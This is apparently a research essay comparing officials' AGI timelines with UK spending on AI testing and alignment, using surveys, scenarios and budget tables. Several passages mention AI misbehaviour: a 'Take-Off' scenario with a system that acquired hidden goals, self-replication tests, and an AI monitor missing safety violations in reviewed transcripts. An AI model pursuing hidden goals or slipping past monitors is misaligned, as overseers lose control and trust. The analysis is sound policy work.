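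In the United States, the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57% of congressional staff polled preferred a mix of federal and state AI rules. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) covers an anonymous March 2026 poll in which 40 Ohio state legislators answered six questions about AI policy and their own use of AI. Most of them used it in their work. *How New Issues Become Polarized* combines a survey of state legislators with case studies of state AI laws. None of these sources includes an AGI date to compare with 2032.

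More than 125 British lawmakers have backed a campaign for the government to recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security (Fortune, 2026). ControlAI, the group behind the campaign, started with no parliamentary contacts and won supporters largely through meetings with politicians, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. The signatures show that the idea has real support in Parliament. Unlike poll responses, though, they come only from people who agree, so they don't measure what the average MP thinks. They also don't show when the signatories expect superintelligence.

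All these surveys cover British or American officials, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn against applying their results to other countries. For China, France and Japan, evidence of what officials expect has to come from plans, speeches and official documents.

### Officials' dates compared with expert forecasts

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that their respondents' timelines are close to those of professional forecasters. They cite a model from the AI Futures Project and a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, but give no dates for either. The Metaculus question is about the first "weakly general" AI, a lower bar than human-level ability in all domains. If forecasters expect the weaker system in the same year that officials expect the stronger one, the officials' timelines are shorter.

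Other forecasts also refer to different events:

| Who made the forecast | What they forecast | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| National security practitioners, 2026 | AI at human level in all domains | 2032 |
| National security practitioners, 2026 | AI significantly above human level in all domains | 2038 |
| Toby Ord, 2026 | Transformative AI | 2038 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
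| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

The practitioners' date of 2032 and the AI researchers' date of 2047 are based on the most similar definitions, but the 15-year gap between them shows little about whether officials and researchers disagree now. The researchers answered in 2023, and they would probably give earlier dates today because AI has advanced so much since then. Several of the practitioners said their own timelines had shortened in recent months.

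The practitioners also seem much more certain than Ord. Their median forecast gave a 90% chance of AGI by 2040, while Ord left a 10% chance that transformative AI would take more than a century. AGI and transformative AI differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. Overconfidence is a more likely explanation, since people without practice in forecasting tend to give ranges that are too narrow.

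Even so, a 50% chance of AGI by 2032 doesn't rule out slow research. In the simple research-lag model, it corresponds to an average wait of just under nine years. A five-year project has a 56% chance of finishing in time and is worth about 0.3*B*, close to its maximum in the model. An official with the median timeline would have good reason to add quick projects, but not to stop training doctoral students.

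### Do officials with shorter timelines want to spend more on safety?

No published survey shows whether officials' views on speed and safety are related to when they expect AGI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked the same people about both, but their mostly descriptive analysis didn't compare the two sets of answers.

Hatz and colleagues came closest to testing whether officials' beliefs about AI affect policy. Their regression found no significant link between officials' expectations of AI and their support for regulating it. Officials who were one step more supportive of regulation, on a five-point scale, expected negative effects to be only about 0.05 of a step larger. Party predicted support for regulation much better, even though Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations on most questions. This gives reason not to assume that beliefs about AI drive policy. But the result may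 not apply to alignment funding, because expecting harm is different from expecting AGI soon, and regulation costs a government far less than research grants do.

Public statements by members of Congress also suggest that a belief in AGI can lead to different policies. For *What Washington Says About AGI*, a blogger had one AI model collect each member's statements and another score them. The post lists 21 members who appear to take AGI seriously and labels seven of them as mainly concerned with winning a race, usually against China. These classifications are rough. For example, one member made the list for calling AI one of the century's most consequential technologies, which many people who don't expect AGI would also say. The search found no substantial statements from 151 members.

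Some officials don't think timelines should affect policy, so a new forecast would probably not change which policies they support. One respondent to the national security survey wrote, "I don't think AGI/ASI are useful constructs to inform policy." Another argued that work on AI for national security could go ahead regardless of how likely AGI is.

The quickest partial test would use the Institute for Security and Technology's dataset, which it has invited outside researchers to analyse. They could compare support for safety between respondents who expect AGI by 2032 and those who expect it later. However, these groups contain only about 70 and 41 people. Under the usual statistical standards, the comparison would reliably detect only a difference of about 26 percentage points or more, so a null result would be weak evidence that the groups don't differ.

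A proper test needs a new survey that asks officials for:

- their probabilities of AGI by several dates, under a single definition
- how they would divide a fixed research budget among alignment, evaluation and making AI more capable, and how much of the alignment money should go to projects longer than three years
- how dangerous they think AGI would be, and how close they think rival countries are to building it
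- whether they have any say over a real budget

The third item matters because an official who expects AGI soon may also think it more dangerous, and that belief could drive their spending. The sample would also have to be larger, since detecting a fairly weak correlation of 0.15 takes about 350 officials. Even that might not be enough if support for slow research rises and then falls as expected dates get nearer, because the rise and fall could cancel out. Researchers would need enough officials in each range of dates to detect this pattern.

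An experiment could show whether timelines cause officials to change their spending. Researchers could give half the officials a credible forecast of AGI by 2030 and the other half an equally credible forecast of 2045, then ask both groups to divide the same budget. Hatz and colleagues have shown that officials will take part in this kind of study. They reminded a random half of their sample that some children born today will be alive in 2100. The reminder had no significant effect on how officials judged AI's long-term impact, but a forecast of AGI within their own careers might have more effect.

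## How do official documents and hearings describe the path of AI progress?

Official documents mostly set out several speeds at which AI might progress, without saying which is most likely. The British government also measures how fast AI is improving, and its estimates of that pace have risen sharply. Some politicians give dates. In the House of Lords, members spoke of superintelligence by 2030 and a minister mentioned money for alignment research, but nobody connected the funding to that timeline.

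### Scenarios without probabilities

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives British departments a shared set of futures against which to test their plans. The office made its first set in 2023, with help from more than 70 experts:

- It chose five factors that were both important and uncertain, such as AI's capability and safety.
- It described two extreme outcomes for each factor in 2030, which gave 32 possible combinations.
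- It removed the implausible or contradictory combinations, which left 13.
- Experts voted for the five most varied and informative, and the office turned each into a story.

The 2026 edition has six factors because the office separated job losses from adoption. Its five scenarios are new. All five scenarios assume that the UK government does nothing, so that departments can see what a policy would change.

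In the "Take-Off" scenario, AI outperforms human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. Automated AI research has set off rapid self-improvement. The United States leads, with China close behind, and speed has taken priority over safety. The leading system has acquired hidden goals during training, and its operators dismiss the warning signs and let it run critical systems. A department is supposed to ask whether its plan would still work in this scenario. A five-year alignment project that began in June 2026, for example, would finish too late, about two years after AI had overtaken human experts.

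The office deliberately gave the scenarios no likelihoods, so they are useful for finding weaknesses in a plan but not for setting a budget. If an alignment programme has value only in Take-Off, its expected value is eight times as high when that scenario has a 40% chance as when it has a 5% chance. The Treasury took part in the workshops, so some officials who control spending know the scenarios, but they would have to estimate the probabilities themselves.

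The office's glossary defines AGI as human-level or better performance across most cognitive tasks. By that definition, AGI arrives by 2030 in three of the five scenarios, including two of the milder ones, where AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks. The office chose the scenarios for variety, so this doesn't mean AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by then. Elsewhere the office cites a stricter definition, covering any cognitive task a person can do, and writes that AGI could come before 2030 or significantly later. It advises policymakers not to fixate on the threshold, since AI could transform society well before reaching it.

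Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, did similar work for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They also gave no probabilities. The two sets of scenarios line up fairly well:

| Progress up to 2030 | Government Office for Science | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | No scenario | AI does tasks that take people hours, with a lot of help |
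| Slows | AI does tasks that take experts days, in fields where answers are easy to check | AI does well-defined tasks that take people hours or days |
| Continues | AI does tasks that take people a month or longer | AI does many professional digital tasks that take people a month |
| Speeds up | AI beats experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI matches or beats people at cognitive tasks |

The scenarios differ mainly at the bottom of the range. Hobbs and colleagues thought that AI might stay at roughly its 2025 level, whereas even the lowest capability score in the British scenarios means AI substantially more capable than today's. The British office had newer evidence. It cites figures from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, showing that the software tasks AI could complete about half the time grew from those that take people about four minutes in March 2024 to those that take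 12 hours in February 2026. In the month the OECD published its scenarios for 2030, AI was therefore already near the boundary between the two slowest ones in software.

The same figures show how quickly official assumptions go out of date. Task length grew from four minutes to 12 hours in 23 months, doubling about every three months. Yet an annex to the British scenarios still gives a doubling time of about seven months, taken from METR's work in 2025. At that rate, AI would have reached tasks of only about 40 minutes by February 2026.

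Hobbs and colleagues also started from METR's older trends. For their fastest scenario, they assumed that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes seven months from October 2025, when their evidence ends, there would be about 15 doublings by mid-2030 instead of the eight under a steady seven-month trend, so AI could handle tasks more than 100 times as long. The doubling times add up to 70 months, so the formula gives tasks of infinite length by August 2031 and is only usable for a few years ahead.

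The OECD paper shows little about what particular governments believe. It represents its authors' views, not those of member countries. Its acknowledgements thank several delegations for their input, but only the United Kingdom's is from the five countries in this comparison.

### Measured trends

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of the institute's own tests of more than 30 AI systems. These are some of its measurements:

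| What the institute measured | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Success at apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks | Just over 10% in early 2024 | 50% in late 2025 |
| Success at software tasks that take an expert at least an hour | Under 5% in late 2023 | Over 40% in mid-2025 |
| Success at tests of skills for self-replication, or copying itself to other computers | 5% in 2023 | 60% in 2025 |
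| Score on open-ended biology questions, relative to experts with PhDs | 40% lower in 2022 | 60% higher in 2025 |

The AI Security Institute called it plausible that this trend would lead to AGI "in the coming years", but warned readers not to treat the report as a forecast.

The AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks AI could complete was doubling roughly every eight months, then shortened this to 4.7 months in February 2026. Its May 2026 blog post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, reports that two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had beaten both trends. The institute didn't know whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

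Doubling every eight months means nearly tripling in a year, while doubling every 4.7 months means growing almost sixfold. The institute estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Reaching eight-hour tasks from there would take more than three years on the slower trend and just under two on the faster one. But by May 2026, Mythos Preview was completing all six of the institute's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt.

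Six tasks is a small sample, and the experts' times are partly estimates. The tests also cover only some of the skills needed for a real cyberattack. But the institute limited how much computing each model could use per task, so the results understate what the models can do. Leaving out any single model kept the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's results for software gave a similar figure of 4.2 months.

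These trends don't give a date for AGI. The AI Security Institute writes that its evidence can't show when AI will reach any particular threshold. Estimating a date would require deciding which task length counts as AGI, and whether success at cybersecurity carries over to work where the right answer is harder to check. The faster trend is more directly useful for deciding when alignment research must be ready. A ministry that planned around the eight-month figure in December 2025 would have had to bring its schedule forward twice by May 2026.

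Automated AI research could make these trends even steeper. In its November 2026 primer, the AI Security Institute warns that AI could advance faster than researchers can measure it or develop and test safeguards, but adds that progress could also slow.

### Pooled expert judgement

Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine specialists in computer science and robotics, most of them academics and none from an AI company. One question was when, if ever, AI would exceed human performance on most relevant capabilities with little or no human input. The paper doesn't publish their dates, but it reports that they expected AI in 2030 to fit the two middle scenarios, in which progress slows or continues. Some also thought superintelligence by 2030 was plausible, while others doubted that AI would match people even within decades.

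Averaging the answers would have produced a date that few of the nine believed. Reporting the disagreement is more honest, but it gives a budget official little help with planning. A median and a range, like those in the survey of American national security practitioners, would have been more useful, even from such a small group.

The best-known attempt to pool expert opinion for governments is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which isn't independent of the OECD's work. The OECD's web page *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* also presents the scenarios and describes them as a contribution to that report. The safety report's lead author, Yoshua Bengio, was one of the nine experts, and Hobbs and colleagues thank members of its writing team. The British scenarios cite the safety report and list Hobbs among their outside advisers, and an AI Security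 Institute official was another of the nine experts. These documents agree that AI could advance at very different speeds, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if separate groups had reached it.

### A committee to watch for AGI

The US Congress ordered the Pentagon to keep monitoring AI progress. In a bill dated July 31 (U.S. Senate, 2025), Senator Mike Rounds proposed setting up an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" by April 1, 2026. The defence act that passed in December has the same deadline but calls the body the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported that the committee would include top military leaders.

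The committee must write policies for advanced AI, including systems that approach AGI, according to a summary by ETO, the Georgetown University research group that runs the AGORA database. It must also study where new techniques are heading and what adversaries can do. ARI, an American advocacy group, says the committee's analysis should also cover timelines for AGI. The law requires the committee to meet every quarter, according to AGORA, so its view could in principle stay more current than a document that takes a year to write.

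Congress therefore set a deadline for the committee but didn't say when it expects AGI. The committee might recommend alignment research to reduce risk, but AGORA's summary of its duties doesn't include funding that research. The emphasis on adversaries fits concern about a race at least as well as concern about losing control of AI. The committee's report to Congress, due in January 2027, should show which concern is stronger and whether the Pentagon is willing to estimate when AGI will arrive.

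### Dates and money in the House of Lords

Lord Fairfax told the House of Lords on January 8, 2026 that companies might develop superintelligence as early as 2030. Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, shows that he offered no forecast or data to support the date. He credited ControlAI with helping him prepare the speech. He gave the country five years to act, and Baroness Cass feared it had even less. Baroness Bennett was sceptical, and said that a growing number of experts doubted that language models could reach human-level intelligence without some kind of physical body.

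Lord Leong, answering for the government, said that some experts believed AGI could arrive by 2030, but didn't name them. He added that nobody could be sure how AI would develop over the next five, ten or 20 years. Shortly before that, he had said the government would distribute up to £15 million for alignment research, which he presented as proof that it was serious about controlling AI. He didn't say that the amount reflected a 2030 date, or that an earlier date would call for more.

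In the same speech, Lord Leong mentioned about £500 million for a unit that supports British AI start-ups, roughly 33 times the £15 million. The two sums pay for different things, so the ratio doesn't measure how much the government cares about safety. The peers who challenged him asked about regulation and the £500 million, but none asked whether £15 million was enough. Those most worried about superintelligence wanted laws, an international agreement or a ban. That would be a sensible preference if they thought alignment research couldn't deliver in five years, but none of them made that argument.

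In the exchange on January 26, the minister said that people still disagreed about whether superintelligence was achievable at all, according to the transcript from Westminster Brief. Relying instead on the AI Security Institute, she cited a sharp rise in AI capabilities over 18 months and called continued growth "almost certain". Her claim goes further than the institute's own trends report, which includes a warning against reading it as a forecast. The exchange produced neither a date nor a research budget.

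### Do governments take their dates from AI companies?

In the March 2025 article *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, Salvaggio argued that policymakers were adopting the expectations of companies that need investors to believe in AGI. The article cites a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey question did not cover timing, so a researcher who expected a new method to produce AGI by 2030 could have given the same answer.

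Salvaggio's argument about definitions is stronger. He noted that in one interview, Ben Buchanan, President Biden's former AI adviser, and the journalist Ezra Klein moved from describing AI that can do anything a person can do at a computer to describing AI that can replace people in demanding jobs. Viscount Camrose raised the same problem in the Lords and asked for a common international definition. Without an agreed definition of AGI, companies can more easily persuade people that it is near.

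There is some evidence of company influence in the Lords. Four of the peers who spoke on January 8 quoted or cited leaders of Anthropic. But they used those statements to argue for regulation or a ban, which a company seeking lighter rules wouldn't want. Company staff had a smaller part in the scenarios. Of the 16 outside experts whom the Government Office for Science thanks, one works at Google DeepMind and one at IBM.

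The British government presents its own tests as an answer to this kind of criticism. Its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes the institute's findings as a way to "cut through hype and misinformation". So far, the tests have supported the companies on the speed of progress. Salvaggio said that claims that AI was getting ten times better every six to nine months were too vague to mean anything. The length of tasks AI can complete is a more precise measure, and between November 2025 and May 2026 the institute found that this length was growing much faster than the institute had first estimated.

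*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic found a further acceleration, with AI capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to three times). AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. A year earlier, Hobbs and colleagues had counted as evidence against their fastest scenario a trial in which AI assistants failed to make expert programmers more productive, but that evidence now looks badly out of date.

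Governments that test AI models still depend partly on the companies that build them. The AI Security Institute could test an early version of Mythos Preview because Anthropic gave it access. METR also depended on Anthropic's cooperation, and Cotra (2026) had to use a redacted version of METR's study for *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, despite working at METR. If a developer grants access, officials can now check how capable its model is without taking the developer's word for it. They still have no comparable way to check a company's claim that AGI will arrive in a particular year.

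### What plans imply when nobody gives a date

When the British health department adapted the government's AI scenarios, it used only the three in which AI at least matches most people at most cognitive tasks by 2030, and asked how the health service would use such systems and who would profit. This is a stronger assumption about AI progress than any ministers made in the Lords. Still, a department may plan for rapid progress to test its policies under the most strain, even if it thinks slower progress is more likely.

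Other plans fit slower progress. Lord Leong told the Lords that the government would train 7.5 million workers in essential AI skills by 2030. This training is a good investment if people still direct AI in 2030, as they do in most of the scenarios. It would lose much of its value in the Take-Off scenario, where most people can no longer contribute much through mental work. The two plans may come from departments that haven't compared their assumptions, which is the problem the shared scenarios are meant to solve.

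The clearest case for early alignment funding is in an annex to those scenarios. The Government Office for Science writes that there is no known way to make AI reliably do what its operators intend, and cites an estimate that investment in AI capabilities may be more than 100 times investment in alignment. It concludes that AI will probably reach human level in dangerous fields such as cyberattack before researchers have robust alignment methods. A government that accepted this would have reason to spend more on alignment no matter when it expected AGI. But the office deliberately left British policy out of the scenarios, so it proposed no budget.

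## What does the United Kingdom expect from AI, and what does it fund?

British ministers now describe very powerful AI as close, and in October 2026 they announced another £120 million for the AI Security Institute. Alignment research has had no comparable increase. Its main British grant programme has run only one round, and none of the money in the October package is labelled for alignment.

| Date | What officials said | What the government or its agencies funded |
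|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Britain should build and adopt advanced AI safely | £100 million for a taskforce |
| November 2023 | Advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm | An AI Safety Institute, with level funding promised for the decade |
| 2024 | The most powerful models need binding rules | £59 million for Safeguarded AI |
| June 2025 to January 2026 | AGI is uncertain but deserves serious attention | £240 million for the institute over four years, and £15 million to launch the Alignment Project |
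| February to April 2026 | Britain should not pause AI development | The Alignment Project reaches £27 million, including partners' money |
| October 2026 | The world is entering an age of superintelligence | £120 million more for the institute, and £40 million for a unit to deal with rogue AI |
| November 2026 | AI may soon improve itself without people | No new research money alongside the warning |

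### The first £100 million came before the Bletchley summit

In April 2023, Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT. The taskforce was set up partly to help Britain build and adopt these models, but it shifted towards safety over the following months. In late October, Sunak warned that people might one day lose control of superintelligence, but he called this extreme and unlikely and said nobody needed to lose sleep over it. A week later he hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. Neither Sunak's warning nor the declaration included an estimate of when this might happen.

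The £100 million is poor evidence that a belief in short timelines led to spending. The government might have funded the taskforce because it expected AGI within a few years, or because it wanted a share of a promising industry.

The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute at the time of the summit. The government promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024/25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. The institute tests the most powerful models before companies release them, studies their risks and advises ministers. It has more than a hundred technical experts, according to *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). But it is a research organisation inside a government department, not a regulator, and it depends on companies' cooperation.

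In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech, but he also said its work would not change. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI's effects on society, objected to the loss of work on bias. Other critics saw the new name as an attempt to please the Trump administration, because Britain and the United States had both refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit a few days earlier.

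The critics' concern about bias was reasonable, but the new name doesn't seem to have hurt alignment research. The institute launched the Alignment Project only five months later. Ministers can easily present loss of control as a security problem, which is harder to do with an unfair credit score.

### A level budget to 2030

The June 2025 spending review gave the institute £240 million for the four years from April 2026, out of £2 billion for the government's wider AI plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology later set out plans to spend £66 million on the institute in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years (DSIT, 2025).

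The institute's budget falls by 9% in the first year. If prices rise by 2% a year, its 2029/30 budget will buy about 16% less than its 2025/26 budget did. DSIT explained in a footnote that the money was to maintain current operations. Of the nine lines in DSIT's table, only the institute's budget and Britain's contribution to EU programmes are lower in 2029/30 than in 2025/26. The budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds risky research, more than doubles, from £184 million to £400 million.

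This plan is hard to reconcile with short timelines. It keeps the budget for testing models level for four years. Two months after DSIT published the plan, the institute reported that the length of the cybersecurity tasks AI can complete was doubling every eight months. At that rate, the tasks would become 64 times as long over the plan's four years.

The plan probably reflects how British budgets work more than what anyone expected from AI. The promise of level funding dated from 2023, and a finance ministry short of money has little reason to reopen a settled figure. DSIT also kept the right to move money between programmes and years, and asked readers to treat the figures as a guide. Still, its stated spending plans up to 2030 made no visible allowance for AI becoming much more capable.

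### One round of alignment grants

The Alignment Project is the clearest British case of public money for alignment. It has awarded £27 million to its first 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each. The AI Security Institute's website *The Alignment Project* gives a range of £50,000 to £1 million per grant. Researchers can also get free computing time and help from the institute's alignment team in shaping their projects. Projects with commercial uses may attract private investors.

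The website lists 16 funders, including three British public bodies: the institute, ARIA and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's largest public research funder. The others include the Canadian and Australian safety institutes, four technology companies and several charitable funds. Apart from OpenAI's £5.6 million, the partners' contributions don't appear to be public. British taxpayers therefore paid at most about £21 million, and probably much less.

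The programme looks more impressive for the partners it attracted than for the amount Britain spent. A fairly small British contribution brought in money from two other governments and from competing companies. It also paid for work that few companies would do themselves, such as the economic theory of incentives for AI systems. But Britain can't easily expand a fund that relies on so many partners when its ministers become more worried about AI.

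The institute doesn't explain on the website why the promised second round became unlikely, but it expects to run other academic grant programmes. Possible reasons are that supervising 60 projects takes up a small alignment team's time, that the partners didn't want to pay again so soon, or that the institute decided it needs faster results than university grants can provide.

The size and length of the next grants would help tell these explanations apart. The institute has run a smaller scheme, the £5 million Challenge Fund, with grants of up to £200,000. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* lists preventing misuse and protecting critical systems from failure among the fund's subjects. If the institute replaces the Alignment Project with small, quick grants of this kind, worry about the deadline becomes the more likely reason for the gap. If it reopens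 the old programme in 2027, the gap was probably administrative.

### Safeguarded AI and the research councils

The Alignment Project isn't the largest British programme in the narrow count. In 2024, ARIA put £59 million behind Safeguarded AI, which tries to give mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do. Suppose that an AI system is to help run an electricity grid. The method works roughly like this:

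1. Researchers build a mathematical model of the grid, including what they don't know about it.
2. They state in the same mathematical language what must not happen, such as a blackout with more than a tiny probability.
3. An AI system proposes a way of running the grid, along with a proof that it meets those conditions in the model.
4. A separate and much simpler program checks the proof, and a "gatekeeper" blocks any proposal that fails.

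Nobody has to trust the AI system that writes the proof, since checking a proof is far easier than finding one. But if the mathematical model of the grid leaves out a way for the grid to fail, a valid proof offers no protection against that failure. The method suits power grids and factories better than a general assistant, because nobody knows how to write a full mathematical model of everything such an assistant might affect.

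Safeguarded AI is a slow and ambitious programme, of the kind that makes most sense if powerful AI is at least several years away. It does not show what timelines ministers expect, because Parliament set ARIA up to be independent and its programme directors, rather than ministers, choose what to fund. The £59 million reflects what ARIA and its advisers thought worth trying. The government's contribution was to create an agency that could fund such risky research.

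UKRI is a much bigger funder, but its spending is harder to classify. The government's February 2026 press release, *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*, describes £1.6 billion for AI between 2026 and 2030, UKRI's largest single area of investment. The release's examples of earlier work are a system that detects faults on railways and an atlas that helps researchers analyse brain scans. Some of the £1.6 billion may well pay for alignment research, since UKRI also supports the Alignment Project, but the narrow count excludes all of it because there is no stated share for alignment.

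Assuming ARIA spreads its £59 million over four years and the Alignment Project's grants last two, Safeguarded AI costs about £15 million a year and the British share of the grants is at most £11 million a year. The narrow count is therefore up to roughly £26 million a year, plus whatever the institute spends on its own alignment team. Counting the institute's whole £60 million budget instead gives a broad count of up to £86 million, which is slightly too high if some of that budget went into the grants. The £26 million is less than 0.2% of DSIT's research budget, which averages £14.6 billion a year.

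### From "uncertain" to "the age of super intelligence"

In written answers in December 2025 and January 2026, ministers called AGI uncertain but worth taking seriously. But the government worried more about missing out on AI than about how fast it was advancing. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, rejected calls to pause AI development as "a double betrayal" of British talent and British interests, according to Caithness Business' *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*.

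Six months later the tone was different. Andy Burnham had become prime minister in July and had given Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, a seat at the cabinet table. In a speech at Imperial College London on October 12, Narayan said the country was crossing the threshold into "the age of super intelligence". He gave no date or definition, and he was comparing AI with the Industrial Revolution, so he may have meant little more than a period of great change. Still, his language was more cautious in January, when he answered a question about AGI, a lower bar than superintelligence, by stressing how uncertain it was.

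Narayan concluded in the speech that a government needs expert institutions as well as laws. He recalled that Parliament had passed laws to protect children in factories long before 1833, but that they had achieved little until the state appointed inspectors. This is an argument for the AI Security Institute and for more spending on testing. It supports alignment research less clearly, since a factory inspector checks machines that someone else has to make safe.

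The Treasury was using much milder assumptions that month. Koopman (2026) reports in *Budget 2026* that the Budget of October 28 cited OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. After ten years, productivity would be 4% to 14% higher than it would otherwise have been. The upper figure would be a very good result for the British economy, but it is far short of what most people mean by superintelligence or transformative AI. The Treasury may simply have used the most respectable estimate available, but its choice matters because its officials control the money.

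### What the October package pays for

The government announced most of its AI package four days before the Budget, in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Budget confirmed the main sums and added a National Agentic Security Unit, whose job is to detect and respond to AI systems that operate outside their intended controls. Koopman puts the whole package at more than £700 million. These are the lines that matter most here, sorted by the two counts:

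| Line | £ million | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | 120 | None stated | 120 |
| National Agentic Security Unit | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | 165 | 0 | 0 |
| Centre for finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| National Cyber Shield | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Cybersecurity of hospitals, schools and councils | 24 | 0 | 0 |
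| Investment in British AI companies | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 539 | None stated | 160 |

The £165 million for biosecurity is the hardest item to classify. Of this, £100 million goes to a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and the rest pays for surveillance and for medical countermeasures against dangerous pathogens. The broad count excludes this spending because it doesn't involve studying or changing AI models, and it would help as much against a natural epidemic as against a weapon made using AI. Including it would bring the count to £325 million. The laboratory will also have up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, which aren't public money.

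The security unit is also a borderline case. It will respond to incidents, which isn't research, but it will also develop ways to monitor AI agents. It focuses on AI that has escaped control, and no other item in the package deals so directly with the danger that worries alignment researchers.

HM Treasury says the institute's £120 million is additional money for testing, research and technical standards, but does not say which years it covers. Spread over the three financial years left in the spending review period after March 2027, it would raise the institute's yearly budget from £60 million to £100 million. Spread over two years, it would double the budget to £120 million. Either way, it more than reverses the cut DSIT had planned.

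On November 30, the Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, wrote that the Budget had put another £500 million behind testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. This is probably the same money as the first six lines of the table, which add up to £479 million and include biosecurity. Only roughly £120 million of it is for testing frontier AI, so the £500 million is not all AI safety funding.

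The package also shifts priorities modestly towards checking AI. In January 2026, *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, a government progress report, put support for British AI companies through the Sovereign AI Unit at up to £500 million, about twice the institute's £240 million. The October package added £120 million for the institute and £60 million for such companies, so the companies now get about £1.60 in total for every £1 that goes to the institute. The government still wants a national AI industry, and *UK Budget 2026* (Chapman, 2026) reported that the same Budget gave critical data centres priority access to the electricity grid.

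### The letter of November 29

The most explicit British statement about the pace of AI came a month after the Budget. On November 29, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the directors of the AI Security Institute, wrote to Burnham about companies' use of AI to build their next models. They said that fully automated AI self-improvement now looked much nearer than it had a few months earlier, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They thought AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but said they were highly uncertain.

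Some of their evidence came from the companies. Anthropic had reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). A rise that steep in six months would make almost any official shorten their timelines, although leading 26% of the work is far from doing all of it without people, and the last tasks to automate may be the hardest.

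De Zoete and Burnikell also gave a reason to fund alignment. They wrote that no known method makes an AI model consistently act as its developers intend, and that no reliable evidence shows that current safety techniques will work for much more capable systems. One possible answer is to have AI systems check each other, but the institute's own tests give some reason to doubt that they are ready. Faisal reports that when OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed transcripts, it missed known safety violations in 19% of them, and in 51% when it could also see a written chain of thought. Oddly, the reviewer did worse with more information, perhaps because plausible reasoning made the behaviour seem acceptable.

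On November 30, Burnham used the letter when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He said that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point" and that he wanted the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office lists four principles for the compact: people should stay in control of AI, developers should be open about risks, independent experts should check their work, and the public should benefit. Burnham also set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and asked companies to work with the institute on new standards.

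These are sensible steps, and Burnham admitted that the world couldn't wait until the leaders' summit in November 2027. But the first principle is that AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. If no known method can ensure this, 20 governments can't achieve it by agreeing to it. They would have to pay for research, or keep companies from building systems that nobody can control. The Prime Minister's Office announced no alignment money with the principles, and the only funding it mentioned was already in the Budget and the last spending review.

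### Did spending follow belief?

In October 2026, beliefs about AI and funding changed together. Narayan gave his speech 12 days before the Treasury announced the £120 million, and he had argued for the kind of institution that received it. But departments usually negotiate a Budget over months, so the speech is very unlikely to have caused the increase. More likely, both came out of the same discussions in the summer and early autumn. The November letter came too late to affect the October funding, although the directors may well have told ministers similar things privately beforehand.

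Short timelines are only one possible reason for the increase. Another is the change in leadership, since the prime minister and the chancellor were both new and this was John Healey's first Budget. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the package to security incidents during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models, which had put governments under pressure to act. Officials who saw AI agents break into computer systems in 2026 could want better defences without having any view about AGI.

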